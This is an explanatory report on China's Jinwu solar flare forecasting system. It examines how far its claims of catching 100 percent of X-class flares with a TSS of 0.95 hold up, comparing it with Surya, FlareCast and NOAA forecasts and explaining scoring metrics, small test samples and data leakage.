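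The learning step is also much simpler than in the plan. Each piece of stored experience has a weight, w. If the central program accepts advice based on that experience, w rises by 0.1 × (1 − w), and if it rejects the advice, w falls to 0.85w. A weight of 0.5 would become 0.55 or 0.425. Experience therefore gains weight whenever the program accepts the advice, even if no flare follows, whereas a forecasting model would have to learn from what the Sun did.

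Tong and colleagues tested the system mainly by replaying observations from before it was installed. On ten past days it found 102 active regions, while the official US list had 100. They do not report a live flare that the system detected and followed on its own. In the paper, the system takes under five seconds to carry out a command written in ordinary language. In July, Gan Xiao reported in China Science Daily that the system had cut the response time to flares to that figure.

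The telescope software is therefore at least in trial use, but no published evidence shows that the full loop is running. The team plans to move the Ganyu system to an isolated network with its own language model. The team had not yet compared that model with MiniMax M2.7 because the station lacked the necessary graphics hardware.

### How other forecasting systems differ

The best-known recent alternative is Surya, a model that NASA and IBM released in August 2025. Surya first learns how the Sun changes, without any flare labels, whereas JW-Flare starts with a general language model and labelled flare cases.

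For this first stage, Surya uses images of the whole Sun from the same NASA satellite. Each set of images has 13 layers, which show hot gas and magnetic fields. Surya compares two sets taken an hour apart and predicts what the Sun will look like over the next few hours, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. The training software can check each prediction against the real images that followed. Every hour of observation provides a new example, so the model has far more to learn from than X-class flares alone.

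Live Science's *IBM and NASA create first-of-its-kind AI* reports that Surya was trained on nine years of data and makes forecasts up to two hours ahead. NASA (2025) first announced 14 years of data, then corrected the figure. Surya has about 366 million parameters, roughly a twentieth as many as JW-Flare's underlying model.

Researchers can then train Surya further for a particular task, such as forecasting flares. SuryaBench, its companion set of tests, includes a flare task with a 24-hour window. The training and test images come from different calendar periods, which is closer to real forecasting than mixing the years together. One weakness is that the model can blur fine magnetic boundaries, which are among the most useful signs of a coming flare.

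FlareCast, another system from 2026, is closer to JW-Flare. According to Shao and colleagues, it uses six magnetic maps of an active region, taken over six hours, to estimate the highest X-ray brightness the region will reach, then converts that estimate into a flare class. The estimate keeps information that a yes-or-no answer loses. If FlareCast predicted a peak of 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ watts per square metre, a forecaster could tell that the flare would fall just short of class X. Its developers also tested it in operation from August to November 2024, but nobody has published a test of this kind for Jinwu.

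### FLARE and other stars

FLARE, the Academy's model for other stars, is a separate project from Jinwu, though the two are easy to confuse. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, mainly from the Institute of Automation, describe the model in *FLARE*. None of them co-wrote the JW-Flare paper.

Other stars are so distant that astronomers usually see them only as points of light and cannot map the magnetic field of each active region. FLARE instead uses a star's light curve, the record of how its brightness changes over time. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, it combines the light curve with the star's past flares and with properties such as its age, mass and rotation speed. Astronomers can use the forecasts to study how stars behave and whether their planets could support life.

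## What catching 100 percent of X-class flares measures

Jinwu's two published scores, a capture rate of 100 percent and a TSS of 0.95, come from sorting forecasts into four groups:

| | A flare followed | No flare followed |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicted a flare | Hit | False alarm |
| The model predicted no flare | Miss | Correct quiet forecast |

The capture rate is hits/(hits + misses), which ignores the right-hand column. The TSS subtracts the share of quiet periods that got a false alarm:

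TSS = hits/(hits + misses) − false alarms/(false alarms + correct quiet forecasts)

A perfect forecaster scores 1. A forecaster who always predicts a flare catches every flare but scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one who never predicts a flare also scores 0 − 0 = 0.

Li Xundian did not say which class of flare the TSS referred to, so it could cover weaker flares. But both figures very likely come from the JW-Flare paper, in which case they are for forecasts of X-class flares within 24 hours. In that paper's test, Shao and colleagues counted 79 hits, no misses, 937 false alarms and 17,933 correct forecasts of no X-class flare. The TSS is therefore 79/79 − 937/18,870, or 0.95.

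### Why most of the alarms can be wrong

Suppose a forecaster with these scores makes 1,000 daily forecasts, and X-class flares occur on 20 of those days. The forecaster catches all 20, but also gives false alarms on 49 (5 percent) of the other 980 days. Only 20 of the 69 alarms, or 29 percent, are right.

Such a forecast would still be very useful. An alarm would raise the chance of a flare from 2 percent to 29 percent, and a day without an alarm would have no flare. But false alarms outnumber hits by more when flares are rarer. In JW-Flare's test, 0.4 percent of the cases came before an X-class flare, and 7.8 percent of the alarms were right.

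The TSS stays at 0.95 in both examples because it does not depend on how common flares are. This makes it useful for comparing models tested on different data, but it can hide a large number of false alarms. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Advances and Challenges in Solar Flare Prediction*, a review by the Jinwu team, recommend other scores for events as rare as X-class flares. One is the F1 score:

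F1 = 2 × hits/(2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A perfect model scores 1 here too. JW-Flare scores 158/1,095, or 0.14.

Most of JW-Flare's 937 false alarms came before flares weaker than X-class, with 290 before M-class flares and 553 before C-class flares. Only 94 were followed by no flare. About 36 percent of all alarms preceded a flare of class M or X, compared with 7.8 percent for class X alone, so the model would be more useful to a radio operator who also worries about M-class flares.

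The choice of score can also change which model looks best. The team trained a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model that caught 76 of the 79 X-class cases and gave 502 false alarms. The 7-billion-parameter model caught three more cases but gave 435 more false alarms. The larger model scores higher on TSS, 0.95 to 0.94, while the smaller model scores higher on F1, 0.23 to 0.14.

### How few flares the test contains

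A model that catches every flare in a small test may still miss some later. If it catches n independent flares without a miss, the highest true miss rate compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Flares caught without a miss | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 79 | 4% |

JW-Flare's 79 cases are not 79 separate flares, so its result is less impressive than the last row suggests. Each case is a three-hour sequence of images. The team made 18,949 sequences from 94,757 test images taken 12 minutes apart, or about one new sequence per hour, so a single flare could supply around 24 of them. The 79 cases could come from as few as three or four flares.

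The test of a second version of the model, which used single images, supports the same conclusion. It included 351 X-class images, about three days' worth. Shao and colleagues do not say how many flares or sunspot regions these images came from. If they came from only four flares, catching all four would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 53 percent.

Other flare papers have the same problem. *Operational Solar Flare Forecasting System Using an Explainable Large Language Model* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) lists both counts for its test, in which 240 X-class samples came from just six regions.

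Flares often come in clusters, so even separate flares are not always independent. Popular Science's *The sun just fired off two massive solar flares* reported an X2.4 and an X2.5 flare about seven hours apart on 23 and 24 April 2026, days before the ScienceOne 100 launch. One daily warning could have covered both. In May 2024, at least four X-class flares came in quick succession, according to Live Science's *X class solar flares hit a new record in 2024*.

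The Sun produced 54 X-class flares in 2024 and 18 in 2025 up to 23 December, according to the Russian solar astronomer Sergey Bogachev in www1.ru's *The Sun Has Slowed Down* (2025). A forecaster would need to catch 59 independent flares in a row to show a miss rate below 5 percent. That is more flares than the Sun produced in 2024, its record year, and at the 2025 rate they would take over three years to occur.

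### How a test can flatter a model

If researchers split their images into training and test sets at random, a model can score well just by recognising sunspot regions from its training data, a problem called leakage.

JW-Flare's main test avoids the most obvious form of data leakage, in which images of the same region appear in both the training and test sets. *Solar Active Region Magnetogram Image Dataset for Studies of Space Weather* (Boucheron, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset, which puts all the images of a region into only one of the training, validation and test sets. The test set has 157 regions.

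*Explainable AI for Solar Flare Prediction* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better a model forecast flares of class C and above when the test regions had also appeared in training. The model's TSS was 0.762 on those regions and 0.734 on new ones. The difference is small, but it could be larger for X-class flares, which come from far fewer regions.

Some leakage can remain even when the training and test data come from different active regions. Active regions on the Sun at the same time sometimes flare together, as *Predicting Solar Flares Using CNN and LSTM on Two Solar Cycles* (2022) points out, so a training region can carry information about a test region. Splitting the data by date would largely prevent this, but *The Deep Learning-Based Dual-Branch Multimodal Fusion Model for Solar Flare Prediction* (2026) notes that a test period chosen by year may contain no major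 flares.

Boucheron and colleagues also adjusted their split after seeing results. Their validation set was easier than their test set, so they moved seven regions with high capture rates into the test set and seven harder ones out. This made the two sets more alike but also made the test set easier than the original random draw. The effect on X-class scores is unknown.

Balancing the test data can be more misleading. Zheng and colleagues had about 20 quiet samples for every flare sample and reduced this to roughly one to one in both the training and test data. On the balanced test, 86 percent of the model's alarms were right. At the original ratio, with the same capture and false alarm rates, only about 24 percent would be right. The Jinwu team kept the natural proportions in its test set, which is the better practice.

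The team's hardest test of JW-Flare used data from January to June 2024, more than five years after its training data ended. The model caught 236 of 331 flare cases, or 71 percent, and gave 1,732 false alarms. Its TSS fell to 0.64. Shao and colleagues attribute the drop to the time between the two datasets and to differences in solar activity.

The team does not name the flare class for this test, but it was almost certainly either X or M5 and above, because only 1.4 percent of the cases were flares, compared with 24 percent in the earlier C-class test. If the class was X, the model missed 95 X-class cases in data from the first half of 2024. The team published this result in the same paper as the 100 percent figure.

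Other models have lost accuracy in the same way. *Investigating the Efficacy of Topologically Derived Time Series for Flare Forecasting* (2025) reports that one model's TSS fell from 0.80 in validation to 0.52 when the researchers ran it as it would be run in daily use.

### X-class forecasts in daily use

The US Space Weather Prediction Center gives the chance of at least one X-class flare anywhere on the Sun each day. Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, checked 9,828 days of these forecasts. X-class flares occurred on 254 of those days.

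The centre's score depends heavily on the probability that counts as a prediction. The table shows two thresholds, along with a simple rule that predicts an X-class flare tomorrow if there was one today. All the forecasts cover 24 hours:

| Forecast | Flare cases or days caught | Alarms that were right | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| JW-Flare, 2010–2018 data | 100% | 8% | 0.95 |
| JW-Flare, early 2024 data (class not stated) | 71% | 12% | 0.64 |
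| US centre, alarm at 5% or more | 93% | 7% | 0.61 |
| US centre, alarm at 50% or more | 8% | 39% | 0.08 |
| Same as today | 21% | 21% | 0.19 |

JW-Flare looks far better than the US centre on the older data, but on the 2024 data its TSS is about the same as the centre's at the 5 percent threshold. Camporeale and Berger chose that threshold because it gave the highest TSS on the same 26 years of forecasts, so the centre's 0.61 somewhat overstates its skill.

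The comparison is also uneven because JW-Flare forecasts one region at a time. Suppose the Sun has six regions, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm on a quiet day. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. A TSS of 0.95 for single regions would fall to about 0.74 for the whole Sun. The real drop could be smaller, because false alarms probably concentrate in the few most complex regions.

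Camporeale and Berger warn that several recent models have published TSS scores above 0.9 but lack the false alarm figures needed to judge them. The JW-Flare paper includes those figures, unlike the press reports.

They also checked two situations that matter to astronauts. In the three days after an X-class flare, the US centre caught 150 of the 151 days with another one, but it also gave alarms on 576 of the 614 days without one, so its forecasts would have told an astronaut waiting for a safe day to work outside almost nothing. After more than 30 days without an X-class flare, the centre caught 56 of the 66 flares that ended these quiet periods, with 1,257 false alarms. No results for Jinwu have been published for either situation.

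Forecasters elsewhere have struggled too. *Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (Kubo, Den and Ishii, 2017) reports that Japan's centre had a Heidke skill score, which measures improvement over chance, of 0.26 for X-class flares and 0.49 for class M and above. JW-Flare scored 0.14 for X-class flares, but Heidke scores tend to fall as events become rarer, which puts forecasts for single regions at a disadvantage. *Verification of Space Weather Forecasts issued by the Met Office* (2018) found that British forecasters struggled to do better than the average flare rate of the previous 120 days.

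### Comparisons with other models

At least one model before JW-Flare also caught every X-class case in a test. The Jinwu team's review lists a 2023 model by Y. Zheng and colleagues that caught 100 percent within 24 hours, with a TSS of 0.75. A 2017 model by Nishizuka and colleagues had a TSS of 0.91 for X-class flares. The review warns against ranking models by these numbers, because each team used different data and test methods.

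The fairest way to compare models is on the same images, and the team published such a comparison only for flares of class C and above. The single-image version of JW-Flare had a TSS of 0.60, a real but modest advantage over the 0.56 of a standard image model trained on the same data. The same comparison for X-class flares would show how much of the 0.95 comes from the model and how much from the test.

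Most recent models forecast flares of class M and above, for which the JW-Flare paper gives no score. Li, Lv and colleagues compared three such forecasts on daily data from February 2022 to June 2024. One was their own model, LLMFlareNet. The others were SolarFlareNet, an online system from a US university, and an average of the forecasts that NASA collects from several models. The ranges show the results with and without images that contain more than one region:

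| Forecast, class M and above, 24 hours | TSS in original test | TSS on daily data |
|---|---|---|
| LLMFlareNet | 0.72 | 0.57–0.69 |
| SolarFlareNet | 0.84 | 0.26–0.27 |
| Average of NASA's collected forecasts | None given | 0.50–0.58 |

SolarFlareNet had the best score in its original test and by far the worst in daily use, so a high score on past data is a poor guide to how well a system will work. LLMFlareNet's lead over the NASA average is less certain than it looks. The larger of the two comparison samples had only 20 flare cases, of which LLMFlareNet caught 17 and the NASA average caught 14. LLMFlareNet's developers also ran the comparison themselves and set each system's threshold to maximize its TSS on the data.

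The US centre's forecasts for the whole Sun had a TSS of 0.58 for M-class flares at its best threshold. Surya, the NASA and IBM model, had a TSS of 0.44 for flares of class M and above in a test on past data, according to the Jinwu team's review. In November 2026, Kadakol, Deshmukh and Bendre wrote in *SHAPE* that reliable operational forecasting of M- and X-class flares was still an open problem.

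### What would make Jinwu's figures comparable

The JW-Flare paper gives the class, the forecast window and all four counts for its main test. To compare the Jinwu system in ScienceOne 100 with other forecasts, its developers would also need to publish:

- whether it is the same model as JW-Flare, and if not, the same details for the new one;
- the number of separate flares and sunspot regions in the test, and their dates;
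- the flare class in the 2024 test;
- results for the whole Sun, including flares near the edge;
- a dated record of live forecasts, with the model and its alarm threshold fixed in advance.

Settling the X-class claim from the live record would take years, but M-class flares are much more common. Bogachev counted 333 in 2025. If the team published Jinwu's daily forecasts for class M and above, other researchers could compare them with the US centre's within months.
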